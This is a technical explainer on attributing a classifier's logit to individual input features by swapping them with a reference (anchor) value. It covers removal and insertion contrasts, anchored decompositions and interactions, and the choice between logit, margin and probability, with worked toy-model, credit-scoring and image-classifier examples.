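# Attributing a classifier's logit to one input feature by swapping it with a reference value

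## Logits, features and the reference input

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to one of several classes based on a description of the case. For example, it may identify a dog's breed from the pixels of a photograph, or predict whether a borrower will repay or default from the fields of a loan application. Feature attribution scores each part of the description by how much it contributed to the model's output on that case. One of the simplest methods is to replace a single part with its value from a reference case, run the model again and record how much the output changes.

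### From features to a logit

Each item in the description is a feature. In a table of loan applications, a feature is usually a column, such as income or the number of late payments. In an image, it can be one pixel or a patch of neighbouring pixels. Somebody has to decide which values to group into one feature. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, treat a borrower's revolving credit limit, balance and utilisation as a single block. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one of the three would produce a record that no applicant could have.

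From the features the classifier computes one raw score per class, which practitioners call the logit and which appears here as z_c for class c. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the class with the highest one wins. To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

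Three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two outcomes, a single logit is enough, and it equals the log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A logit of zero then means even odds. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, new information raises a borrower's probability of default from 10 to 20 percent, which multiplies the odds by 2.25 and raises the log odds by 0.81.

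In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the individual features. For models with several classes, they split the logit. They distinguish attribution from interpretability, which is the extent to which a person can predict or audit the behaviour of the model as a whole from its structure.

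A model small enough to check by hand helps to fix these ideas. It has three features and the logit

z_c = −1 + 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁²x₂ + 0.5x₃

For the input (1, 1, 1), the logit is 5.5. Even though we know the whole formula, how much of that is due to x₁ depends on the value that replaces x₁. Replacing it with 0 lowers the logit to 0.5, while replacing it with 0.5 lowers the logit only to 2.25. Replacing it with 1 changes nothing, because x₁ is already 1.

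### Compared with what?

This dependence on the reference can determine what an auditor concludes about a real system. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use a toy model that recommends movers for a job. It scores applicants only by sex, giving men 1 and women 0. In their example population, 90 percent of applicants are men, so the average score is 0.9 and a male applicant exceeds it by 0.1. Against a reference group with equal numbers of men and women, the average is 0.5 and he exceeds it by 0.5. Because the model uses only sex, that feature's attribution is the entire excess, either 0.1 or 0.5. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the 0.1 might well conclude that sex hardly mattered to the model.

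Changing the comparison group can also change how the features rank. In a simulation of credit records, Sudjianto and Burakov follow one declined applicant, who has a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and uses 53 percent of the available revolving credit. When they compare the applicant with a broad sample of people who only just passed, the delinquency accounts for the largest share of the gap in scores. They then compare the applicant with people who also only just passed but have more similar delinquency histories. This group uses 27 percent of its revolving credit on average, and credit use now accounts for the largest share. The model and the applicant's record are unchanged, but delinquency explains little of the remaining gap when the comparison group has the same problem. This single simulated case doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

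US credit rules also leave lenders to choose a reference. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the rule on giving reasons for refusing credit, describe comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and comparisons with all applicants. Two compliant lenders could therefore give the same person different main reasons. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) reported that attributions were sensitive to the choice of reference and that lending had no obvious one. A comparison with the average customer is easy to understand but may be of little use to someone who wants to know what to do next.

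When people ask for an explanation in ordinary conversation, they usually already have a comparison in mind. According to social science research cited in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), people ask "why this and not that?" when they expected something else to happen. If someone expected "magpie" and asks why a classifier labelled a picture as another bird, they learn nothing from an attribution to the beak, feathers, wings and feet, because a magpie has all of those too.

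### The anchor and the swapped input

The anchor, written a, is the reference case that supplies the replacement values. Many papers call it the baseline or the reference. The input, written x, is the example whose classification needs explaining. A swapped input, which Merrick and Taly call a composite input, takes some of its features from x and the rest from a. The notation "x with aᵢ" means the input with only feature i replaced by the anchor's value, and "a with xᵢ" means the anchor with only feature i replaced by the input's value.

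In the small model, take (0, 0, 0) as the anchor. Its logit is −1 and the input's is 5.5, so the difference to account for is 6.5. Replacing the first feature gives the swapped input (0, 1, 1), with a logit of 0.5. With three features, there are eight combinations of input and anchor values, including the input and the anchor. Because this number doubles with each added feature, looking at one feature at a time is attractive, but it also leaves most combinations untried.

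Under this definition, a feature with the same value in the input and the anchor scores zero, however heavily the model relies on it. For example, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, attributed a digit classifier's loss (its error on a given image) to the pixels of a handwritten 4, and used zero, the value of an empty pixel, as one of the replacements. The gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but the pixels in the gap are already empty, so replacing them with zeros changes nothing and they get no credit. One has to replace them with ink to see that the gap matters.

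### Occlusion, removal and anchored decompositions

In image recognition, the swap goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which tested whether a network was locating the object in a picture or relying on its surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image, a procedure that became known as occlusion, and recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label at each position. On a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. On a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the network's fifth layer responded to the text on the bodywork, but the final classification was most sensitive to the wheel, so inspecting that layer alone would have misidentified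 the part of the picture that mattered most. The grey square corresponds to the anchor's value for a patch of pixels, although Zeiler and Fergus tracked a probability and not a logit.

Occlusion turned out to have many relatives. Covert and colleagues collected 26 explanation methods that all measure a feature's influence by removing it, and showed that three choices are enough to specify each of them:

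- how the method removes features;
- which output it examines, such as the probability of a class or the model's error;
- how it summarises the results, for instance by removing each feature on its own or by averaging over many combinations.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so each method needs a convention for removing one. Some methods insert a fixed default, as the method in this report does. Others average the output over many possible values, blur part of the image, or train a new model without the feature. Covert and colleagues list occlusion among the methods that replace features with zeros, whereas Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square. The two descriptions may agree, because Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every picture, and a zero after that step is roughly grey.

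Covert and colleagues compared 30 combinations of removal rule and summary on a model trained on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used each combination to score the model's 12 features for 256 people. Two removal rules gave results far from all the rest. One replaced a feature with its mean or most common value, and the other replaced it with values drawn uniformly from its range. Covert and colleagues count this against the two rules because their standard is a set of separate models, each trained on a different subset of the features.

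That standard is open to dispute, because a retrained model is a different model. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, hold that the explanation of a decision should use only the model that made it. Covert and colleagues themselves allow that other removal rules may be preferable for users who care about how the model calculates its prediction. The census result is therefore good evidence that using a fixed default measures something different from retraining, but weaker evidence that the resulting attributions are wrong.

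The word "anchor" comes from numerical analysis, where an anchored decomposition writes a function of many variables as a sum of simpler pieces. The first piece is the function's value at a chosen anchor point. Each variable then adds a piece, found by moving that variable alone away from the anchor. Each pair adds a piece for whatever the single moves left unexplained, and so on for larger groups. For the small model at (1, 1, 1), the pieces are −1 for the anchor, 2, 1 and 0.5 for the three features singly, and 3 for the first two features together, which add up to 5.5. Mase and colleagues trace the decomposition back at least to work by Sobol' in 1969 and note that chemists use it under the name "cut-HDMR". Owen (2017), in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives*, recommends it for functions with so many variables that a computation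 can move only a few of them from a default value, which he calls a natural anchor.

The sum is exact wherever the anchor lies, as *ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models* (2019) points out, and a well-placed anchor merely lets the first few pieces approximate the function closely. For a numerical analyst this makes the anchor a matter of efficiency. Attribution is less forgiving, because there the separate pieces are the result, and they do change with the anchor. (The explanation method named Anchors, which produces if-then rules under which a prediction stays the same, is a different thing.)

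### What the model uses, what causes the outcome and what to change

A swap changes one feature of the model's input and holds the others fixed, so any change in the logit is the effect of that feature on the calculation. This reasoning is John Stuart Mill's method of difference, and psychologists call it a subtractive counterfactual. Covert and colleagues stress that it concerns causality within the model. Whether the feature causes the outcome in the world is a separate question, which observational data can rarely settle.

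In credit scoring, a feature can strongly affect a model's output without causing people to default. Recent credit applications, late payments and high utilisation can all be signs of the same financial stress. A model may rely heavily on the number of recent applications because people in financial trouble tend to make more of them. The swap will then correctly give that feature a high score, even if applying for credit doesn't cause default. A score of zero can also be misread. Mase and colleagues consider a lending algorithm that never reads a protected attribute such as race. Swapping that attribute can't change the output, but this isn't evidence that the algorithm treats the groups alike, since other fields can carry much of the same information. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

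A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change, and attribution is a poor guide to that. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes an applicant who learns that income was the most important feature and that credit card debt contributed nothing. This tells the applicant what may have led to the refusal, but not what to change. According to *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), attribution methods use baselines to separate the importance of the features and do not search for a new input with a favourable result, so the reference input is not a target for the applicant to aim for.

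Swapping a feature with a large score may still not change the decision. Suppose the small model chooses between two outcomes by whether the logit is above zero. The logit starts at 5.5, and the lowest value that any single swap reaches is 0.5, so no single swap changes the decision. Replacing the first two features together lowers the logit to −0.5, which does change it. In one test, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that 22.2 percent of the people a model refused had a fixed prediction, meaning that no action available to them could change it. Any explanation that highlights features for these people to work on would mislead them.

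There can still be good reason to tell people what counted against them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) contrasts the principal reasons that the law requires lenders to give with counterfactual explanations, which suggest changes that would have led to a different decision. It argues that the two serve different goals and that there is no natural way to choose between them. Swapping in a reference value gives something closer to a principal reason. It can identify a short credit history as the field that counted most against an applicant, relative to the reference value, even though the applicant can't lengthen that history in time to reapply next month.

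## Swapping one feature, in either direction

Scoring one feature with a swap takes two runs of the model and a subtraction. To score every feature of an input:

1. Choose the class c, the input x and the anchor a.
2. Run the model on x and note the logit z_c(x).
3. Copy x and overwrite feature i with the anchor's value, leaving the other features as they are.
4. Run the model on this swapped input and subtract its logit from z_c(x).
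5. Go back to the original x and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next feature.

This gives each feature a score in the same units as the logit. A positive score means the logit fell when the anchor's value replaced the input's, so the input's value favours class c more than the anchor's does. A negative score means the opposite. In a model with two outcomes, a score of 0.69 means the input's value doubles the odds of class c compared with the anchor's.

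A model with n features needs n + 1 runs, one for x and one for each swapped input. A table with 20 columns takes 21 runs. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels would take 65,537 if every pixel counted as a feature, which is one reason to swap patches instead. In the catalogue that Covert and colleagues compiled, only the methods that change one feature at a time need just one combination per feature. Several others, computed exactly, need all 2ⁿ combinations, more than a million for 20 features. Using one fixed reference value per feature also reduces the number of runs. Each combination then takes one run, whereas methods that average over many replacement values need a varying number of runs to estimate each average (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*).

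### Removal and insertion

The steps above start from the input and bring in one value from the anchor. It is just as easy to start from the anchor and bring in one value from the input. The two versions are:

removal contrast of feature i = z_c(x) − z_c(x with aᵢ)

insertion contrast of feature i = z_c(a with xᵢ) − z_c(a)

Removal and insertion both subtract the logit with feature i at the anchor's value from the logit with feature i at the input's value, so the sign means the same thing in each. Removal keeps the other features at the input's values, so it measures how much the logit depended on feature i for this input. Insertion keeps them at the anchor's values, so it measures how much feature i could have raised the logit by itself.

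The running example is the small model from the previous section, z_c = −1 + 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁²x₂ + 0.5x₃, whose logit is 5.5 at the input (1, 1, 1) and −1 at the anchor (0, 0, 0), a gap of 6.5. The single swaps give these results:

| Feature | Logit after removal | Removal contrast | Logit after insertion | Insertion contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
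| x₃ | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | 9.5 | | 3.5 |

Both columns rank the features in the same order, but the relative sizes differ. The effect of x₁ is ten times that of x₃ under removal, but only four times under insertion. Neither column adds up to 6.5.

The two contrasts can even differ in sign. Fumagalli and colleagues scored the words of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" in a language model that rates sentiment from −1 to 1. Inserting the word "but" alone lowered the rating. Removing it from the full sentence also lowered the rating, so its contribution there was positive. They found strong positive interactions between "but" and "bad" and between "but" and "enjoyable", which makes sense for a word that signals a change of direction. Someone who ran only one of the two contrasts would have found only one of these signs for "but".

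Removing a single feature is much more common than adding one. Of the 26 methods that Covert and colleagues catalogued, occlusion and several others remove features one at a time. Only one method adds them one at a time, and it trains a separate model on each feature. Computing both contrasts for n features takes 2n + 2 model runs. With three features, those eight runs cover every combination of input and anchor values, but with 20 features, the runs cover only 42 of the 1,048,576 combinations.

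### Was the feature needed, and would it have been enough?

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan et al., 2020) applies philosophers' distinction between necessary and sufficient causes to classifiers. In this account, a feature's value is a "but-for" cause of a prediction if changing that feature alone changes the prediction. The value is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take.

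Very few features of a realistic model fully pass both tests. Mothilal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. No single feature is sufficient for a 1, since even x₁ contributes only 0.4. They therefore relax both conditions into fractions. Necessity becomes the fraction of contexts (settings of the features) in which changing the feature changes the prediction, and sufficiency becomes the fraction in which fixing the feature preserves it.

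A removal contrast tests necessity in one context, the input, and an insertion contrast tests sufficiency in one context, the anchor. Both contrasts measure how far the logit moves, whereas Mothilal and colleagues check whether the predicted class changes.

In the running example, the model predicts class c whenever the logit is above zero. Removing x₁, the feature with the largest removal contrast, leaves the prediction unchanged. Inserting x₁ into the anchor adds only 2 logits, but this raises the logit from −1 to 1 and changes the prediction to c. So x₁ is enough to produce the prediction, even though the prediction doesn't depend on having it.

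Across all eight combinations of zeros and ones, counted equally, the model always predicts class c when x₁ = 1. It does so in three of the four cases where x₂ = 1, and the same holds for x₃. Among the cases where the model predicts class c and a given feature is 1, changing that feature to 0 reverses the prediction three times out of four for x₁ and one time out of three for each of the others. x₂ and x₃ tie on these measures, even though their removal contrasts are 4 and 0.5. Most of what x₂ adds to the logit comes when x₁ is present, and x₁ alone already puts the logit above zero.

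Using three financial datasets, Mothilal and colleagues tested whether highly scored features were necessary or sufficient. They took scores from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input, and from SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the others. For 200 test cases, they then searched for altered inputs that would change the prediction. To measure a feature's necessity, they let the search change only that feature, and to measure its sufficiency, they let the search change all the others.

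On the German-Credit data, which have 20 features, the necessity of the three top-ranked features was never above 50 percent and often below 30. Changing the features outside the top three altered the prediction almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero on both this dataset and one on personal incomes. The closest to an exception was the loan grade in data from LendingClub, a lender that assigns the grade to summarize a borrower's prospects. LIME's top feature was nearly always the grade, and changing the top feature was almost always enough to produce one altered prediction. But the grade's sufficiency stayed below 20 percent with the search tool that looked for a varied set of alterations.

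Part of this result follows from the design. A single feature is at a disadvantage against 17 others that can change together, and the sufficiency test lets 19 features take almost any value to try to overturn the prediction. Mothilal and colleagues partly attributed the contrast in German-Credit to the number of features. They also found that necessity generally rose with a feature's rank, so the scores did carry information about which features could change the prediction, although the feature ranked most important was far from decisive.

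### Why the contrasts miss the gap

The removal contrasts in the running example add up to 9.5 and the insertion contrasts to 3.5, when the gap is 6.5. The anchored decomposition from the previous section accounts for both errors. Let g_T be its term for the set of features T. Write "a with x_S" for the anchor with all the features in a set S replaced by the input's values. The terms satisfy

z_c(a with x_S) = Σ g_T, summed over all T contained in S

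In other words, the logit of any swapped input is the sum of the terms whose features all come from the input. Solving for the terms gives a formula with alternating signs:

g_T = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) z_c(a with x_S), summed over all S contained in T

Here |T| is the number of features in T. For the first two features of the running example, the formula takes the logit with both features in, subtracts the logits with each one alone, and adds the anchor's logit, which gives 5 − 1 − 0 + (−1) = 3. This is the interaction, the part of the change that appears only when both features change together.

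*On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) gives formulas of this type for a family of decompositions that differ in how they eliminate a variable. One way is to set the variable to the anchor's value. Game theorists call the same terms Harsanyi dividends, the part of a team's earnings that no smaller team within it can account for. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that only one set of terms reproduces the value of every combination. Once the anchor is fixed, the model alone therefore determines the size of the interaction.

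Inserting feature i into the anchor adds only the term gᵢ, so the insertion contrast is gᵢ. Removing feature i from the input removes every term that involves it, so the removal contrast is the sum of all g_T with i in T. This is a special case of a general identity from game theory, which Gevaert and Saeys (2024) give in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. For x₁, insertion gives 2 and removal gives 2 + 3 = 5.

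Adding up over the features shows what each sum gets wrong:

sum of insertion contrasts = gap − Σ g_T, over all T with two or more features

sum of removal contrasts = gap + Σ (|T| − 1) g_T, over the same sets

Insertion misses all interactions because it never puts in two of the input's values together. Removal counts each interaction once for every feature in it. The only interaction in the running example is the pair term of 3, so the insertion sum is 3 too low and the removal sum is 3 too high.

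The two errors are the same size only because no interaction involves more than two features. Fumagalli and colleagues use the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ to illustrate the weights. It rises by 5 between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The insertion contrasts are 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3, or 2 too few. The removal contrasts are 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 8, or 3 too many. The removal error is larger because removal counts the three-way term three times.

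A large discrepancy in the sums proves that some interactions exist, but a match doesn't rule them out, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. For the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂x₃, between the same two points, both sums equal the gap of 3, yet the insertion contrasts are 1, 1 and 1 while the removal contrasts are 3, 1 and −1. Comparing the two contrasts for each feature is a better check, though the contrasts for x₂ are equal even though it takes part in both interactions.

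When a feature doesn't interact with any other feature, its two contrasts are equal, as they are for x₃ in the running example. Gevaert and Saeys call such a variable additive, meaning the function is the sum of a part that depends only on this variable and a part that doesn't depend on it. If every feature is additive, both sums equal the gap.

Covert and colleagues interpret the contrasts as coefficients of linear models. Fitting a linear model to only the input and its n single removals gives the removal contrasts, and fitting one to only the anchor and its n single insertions gives the insertion contrasts. Each set of scores therefore describes the classifier's behaviour exactly up to one swap from its starting point, but gives the wrong logit when extended to the other end. Subtracting all three removal contrasts from the input's logit of 5.5 predicts −4 at the anchor, where the true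 logit is −1. Adding all three insertion contrasts to −1 predicts 2.5 at the input instead of 5.5.

Both contrasts lack completeness but have the other properties we want from a division of credit. According to Covert and colleagues, a feature that never makes a difference scores zero, two features that always make the same difference get equal scores, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores. Shapley values keep these properties and restore completeness by averaging a feature's contribution over all combinations of the others.

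Whether an effect counts as an interaction also depends on the anchor. Mase and colleagues note that a term is zero if any of its features has the same value in the input and the anchor. If the anchor in the running example is (0, 1, 0), the pair term is zero and its 3 logits become part of g₁, which rises from 2 to 5. Both contrasts now give 5, 0 and 0.5, which add up to the new gap of 5.5. The model still multiplies x₁² by x₂, but because x₂ is 1 in both the input and the anchor, the multiplication looks like a larger effect of x₁.

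### Either one will do, or both must be there

The contrasts disagree most when two features are perfect substitutes or when the logit depends on having both at once. Take the input x = (1, 1) and the anchor a = (0, 0), and let the logit be the larger of the two values in one model and the smaller in another. Both models have a logit of 1 at x and 0 at a.

| Logit | Removal contrasts | Insertion contrasts | Terms g₁, g₂ and g₁₂ |
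|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1, 1 and −1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0, 0 and 1 |

With the maximum, the two features are redundant. Either one is enough to produce the full logit, so removing one changes nothing while the other is present. Removal therefore attributes nothing to either feature, although together they account for the entire gap, and insertion attributes the entire gap to each. The minimum is a conjunction, which needs both features, so the pattern reverses. Removing either feature eliminates the full logit, and inserting only one leaves the logit unchanged from its reference value.

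A contrast of zero therefore needs the most careful interpretation. A removal contrast of zero can mean that the model doesn't use the feature, that the input and the anchor have the same value, or that another feature compensates for the removal. An insertion contrast of zero can mean that the feature affects the logit only in combination with another feature that is still at its anchor value.

An ordinary threshold can produce a conjunction. In a poster by Mothilal and colleagues, a model answers 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, with both features between 0 and 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 0.55, and setting either feature to 0 brings it below 0.5. Both features are therefore equally necessary for the answer at (1, 1), although the coefficient of x₁ is 4.5 times that of x₂. With (0, 0) as the anchor, swapping features changes the model's 0-or-1 answer exactly as it would change the minimum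 of x₁ and x₂. SHAP gives the features 0.69 and 0.28. Two methods that score a feature by how often it changes in altered inputs that get a different answer give both features between 0.97 and 1.

Fumagalli and colleagues found both patterns in Californian housing data. They trained a model to predict house prices and measured how much each feature contributed to the variance of its predictions. Latitude and longitude had a negative interaction, a sign of redundancy. Median income contributed almost nothing alone but a great deal once its interactions were included, particularly those with latitude and longitude. These results are averages over the whole dataset rather than effects of a single swap, but they indicate that the choice between the two contrasts can decide whether a variable such as income looks important.

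Correlation in the data differs from redundancy in the model. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give scores near zero to correlated features that matter a great deal as a group. With fixed reference values, this happens only if the model can use one feature in place of another. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated four features with correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 and explained a model fitted to them. With fixed reference values, the correlation made no difference to the scores. When they instead filled in a missing feature based on the remaining ones, a correlation of 0.9 made the removal scores small, because the remaining features supplied most of the missing information. The same correlation also gave a feature that had no part in the true formula an insertion score as high as the others'.

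The fixed anchor has its own weakness with correlated features. Mase and colleagues mention the concern that training may lead a model to rely very unequally on two highly correlated features. Suppose that two columns of a table are identical. Models with the logits 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ then give the same predictions for every row. With 1 in both columns and an anchor of zeros, the first model's scores are 2 and 0, and the second's are 1 and 1, by both removal and insertion. Each model's scores correctly reflect its formula, but nobody could distinguish the two models by looking only at their predictions.

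### Swapping groups

Swapping interacting features together as a single block accounts for an interaction that individual swaps miss. In the running example, removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the logit from 5.5 to −0.5, and inserting them together raises it from −1 to 5, so the contrast is 6 in both directions. Feature x₃ scores 0.5 either way, and the two scores add up to the full gap of 6.5. In any model, if every interaction lies inside one of the blocks, the two contrasts agree for each block and the scores add up to the gap.

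For a block G, the insertion contrast is the sum of all terms whose features lie inside G. The removal contrast also includes every term with features both inside and outside G. Occlusion with a grey square removes a block of pixels, while ArchAttribute, one of the methods Fumagalli and colleagues classify, inserts blocks into a fixed reference.

Scoring a given set of k blocks takes only k + 1 runs, but the scores are less detailed. The two features of the maximum score 1 as a block, and so do the two features of the minimum, so the block score can't show whether either feature is enough or both are needed, whereas the single contrasts can. A block score can also hide strong effects that cancel out, and a block containing every feature scores the whole gap and explains nothing.

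More of the computation goes into finding the right blocks when nobody knows them in advance. Sometimes they can be identified from knowledge of the data, as with credit limit, balance and utilisation, but otherwise one has to search. After the anchor and the single insertions, each pair term takes one more run, for a total of 211 runs to cover all pairs among 20 features. The same features form 1,140 sets of three and 184,756 sets of ten. Searching pairs isn't always enough. If the logit is the maximum of three features with equal values, removing any two of them still doesn't change it.

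Running both single contrasts reveals that case with little computation, because insertion gives each of the three features the full score. But both contrasts fail on some models. For example, let the logit be the larger of min(x₁, x₂) and min(x₃, x₄), with an input of ones and an anchor of zeros. Removing any one feature leaves the other pair intact, so the logit stays at 1. Inserting any one feature doesn't complete a pair, so the logit stays at 0. All eight contrasts are therefore zero, although the gap is 1.

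*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) looks for small sets of features that are sufficient or necessary. When its definitions are adapted to a fixed anchor, a set is sufficient if keeping it and replacing everything else leaves the logit close to z_c(x). A set is necessary if replacing it and keeping everything else brings the logit close to z_c(a). Necessity is more demanding than a large removal contrast, since the logit has to fall all the way to the anchor's level. In the four-feature model, the smallest sufficient sets are the two pairs inside the minima, and the smallest necessary sets take one feature from each pair. In the running example, x₁ and x₂ together are both sufficient and necessary to within 0.5 logits, but neither feature is sufficient or necessary alone.

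For models in general, finding the best small set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The paper therefore solves an approximate version, in which a pixel can be partly in the set, and applies it to a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. Some of the scans showed several haemorrhages. In these, the sufficient sets marked one or two of the haemorrhages but never all of them. The necessary sets included at least part of every haemorrhage, and in one scan the network's output fell to about 0.64, its value for the average image, only when all the affected regions were masked. A radiologist who saw only the sufficient set might conclude that the remaining haemorrhages had no effect on the output, when each of them was helping to keep it up.

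## Which output to compare: logit, margin or probability

So far, each contrast has been a change in z_c, the logit of one class. The same model runs also produce that class's probability and the logits of the other classes, and a swap that changes one of these outputs substantially can have little effect on another.

### Why the logit is the usual choice

Near 0 and 1, a probability changes little as the log odds change. With two outcomes, the slope of the probability against the log odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. In the earlier credit example, a rise of 0.81 in log odds took a borrower's risk of default from 10 to 20 percent. The same rise would take a probability of 98 percent only to 99.1 percent.

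Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the problem with using probabilities through a model whose logit is x₁ + x₂. The reference values are both 0, which gives a probability of 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability is almost 1, and their method, DeepLIFT, gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0. If both features are 100, the probability is still almost 1, so each gets 0.25. The score of x₁ has halved although its contribution to the logit has doubled, so they compute contributions to the logit instead. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, also use the logit, because the probability flattens near 0 and 1, which shrinks the gradients that their attributions depend on.

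Log odds also add up evidence. If the features are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives

log odds of c given x = log prior odds of c + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | c) / P(xᵢ | not c)]

When the logit is additive, swapping a feature changes only that feature's term, whatever the other features are, but the resulting change in probability depends on them. In the running example so far, with z_c as the log odds of class c, feature x₃ contributes 0.5 to the logit whether it is removed from the input or inserted into the anchor. Removing it lowers the probability by 0.003, while inserting it raises the probability by 0.109. On the probability scale, x₃ therefore appears to interact with the other features, although it doesn't in the logit.

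Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, gave an early treatment of the choice of scale. They compared a model's prediction for a case with its prediction when one attribute is unknown, which they approximated by averaging the predictions over the attribute's possible values. Writing p for the probability of the class with the attribute and q for the probability without it, they proposed three scores:

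- the difference of probabilities, p − q;
- the information difference, log₂ p − log₂ q;
- the weight of evidence, log₂ [p/(1 − p)] − log₂ [q/(1 − q)].

The logarithms become infinite at probabilities of 0 or 1, so they moved the probabilities slightly away from those values. The weight of evidence in a two-outcome model equals the removal contrast of the logit when it is computed with one anchor value instead of the average and with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

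### Adding a rival class

With several classes, the sign of z_c no longer decides the prediction. Give the running example a rival class d with the logit

z_d = 1 + 4x₁

The margin is z_c − z_d, and the model predicts c when the margin is positive. Replacing one feature of the input at a time with the anchor's zero gives these results:

| Input to the model | z_c | z_d | Margin | Probability of c |
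|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| x₁ replaced | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| x₂ replaced | 1.5 | 5 | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| x₃ replaced | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing x₁ lowers the logit z_c by 5, and removing x₂ lowers it by 4, so x₁ ranks higher by logit. But removing x₁ also lowers the other class's logit by 4, because x₁ supports both classes, so the margin falls by only 1. Removing x₂ lowers the margin by 4, because x₂ supports only class c. Feature x₂ therefore ranks higher by margin, and also by probability.

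The outputs disagree more sharply under insertion. Putting x₁ = 1 into the anchor raises z_c by 2 and z_d by 4. The margin therefore falls from −2 to −4 and the probability of c falls from 0.12 to 0.02, even though the rise in z_c alone looks like evidence for class c.

### A function shared by every logit

The conflict comes from a property of softmax called shift invariance. Add the same function h(x) to every class's logit. The probability of class c becomes

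exp(z_c + h) / Σ_k exp(z_k + h) = e^h exp(z_c) / (e^h Σ_k exp(z_k)) = p_c

The factor e^h cancels, so every probability stays the same on every input. The contrasts of a single logit do change:

new removal contrast = old removal contrast + h(x) − h(x with aᵢ)

new insertion contrast = old insertion contrast + h(a with xᵢ) − h(a)

The margin is immune, because (z_c + h) − (z_d + h) = z_c − z_d.

In the running example, adding 10x₃ to both logits raises the removal contrast of x₃ from 0.5 to 10.5 and makes it the top feature. Adding −5x₁ instead gives x₁ a removal contrast of zero. Neither change affects any prediction. Suitable feature weights in h can produce any set of removal scores for the features whose values differ between the input and the anchor. A contrast in one of several logits therefore reflects how a particular network implements its classifier, and another network could implement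 the same classifier with quite different scores.

A two-outcome model with a single logit doesn't have this problem. The other class has an implicit logit fixed at zero, so any change to the single logit changes the probability. Popoola and Sheppard's classifier is of this type, so they can safely use the logit.

Ordinary training does nothing to remove a function added to all the logits. It usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct class, which depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two training runs could therefore produce models that make the same predictions near an input but whose single-logit attributions rank the features in opposite orders.

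A companion paper by Lerma and Lucas (2023), *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classifier. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then ran Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to produce a heatmap of the regions that support a class. In a picture of a football on grass, the logit heatmaps for both "soccer ball" and "maze" now highlighted the top left corner. The same happened with a picture of a dog. The heatmaps for the probabilities didn't change. Lerma and Lucas add that much of the argument extends to methods based on finite differences, which include swapping a feature with a reference value.

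The network in that demonstration was altered on purpose, so the demonstration doesn't show how large the shared part is in unaltered networks. There is some evidence that unaltered networks can mislead in a similar way. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, applied Grad-CAM to a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The heatmap also highlighted the boxer when the output was the logit for "tiger cat", but not when it was the probability. This is only one picture, but the result is what one would expect if the boxer's part of the image raised the logits of both classes.

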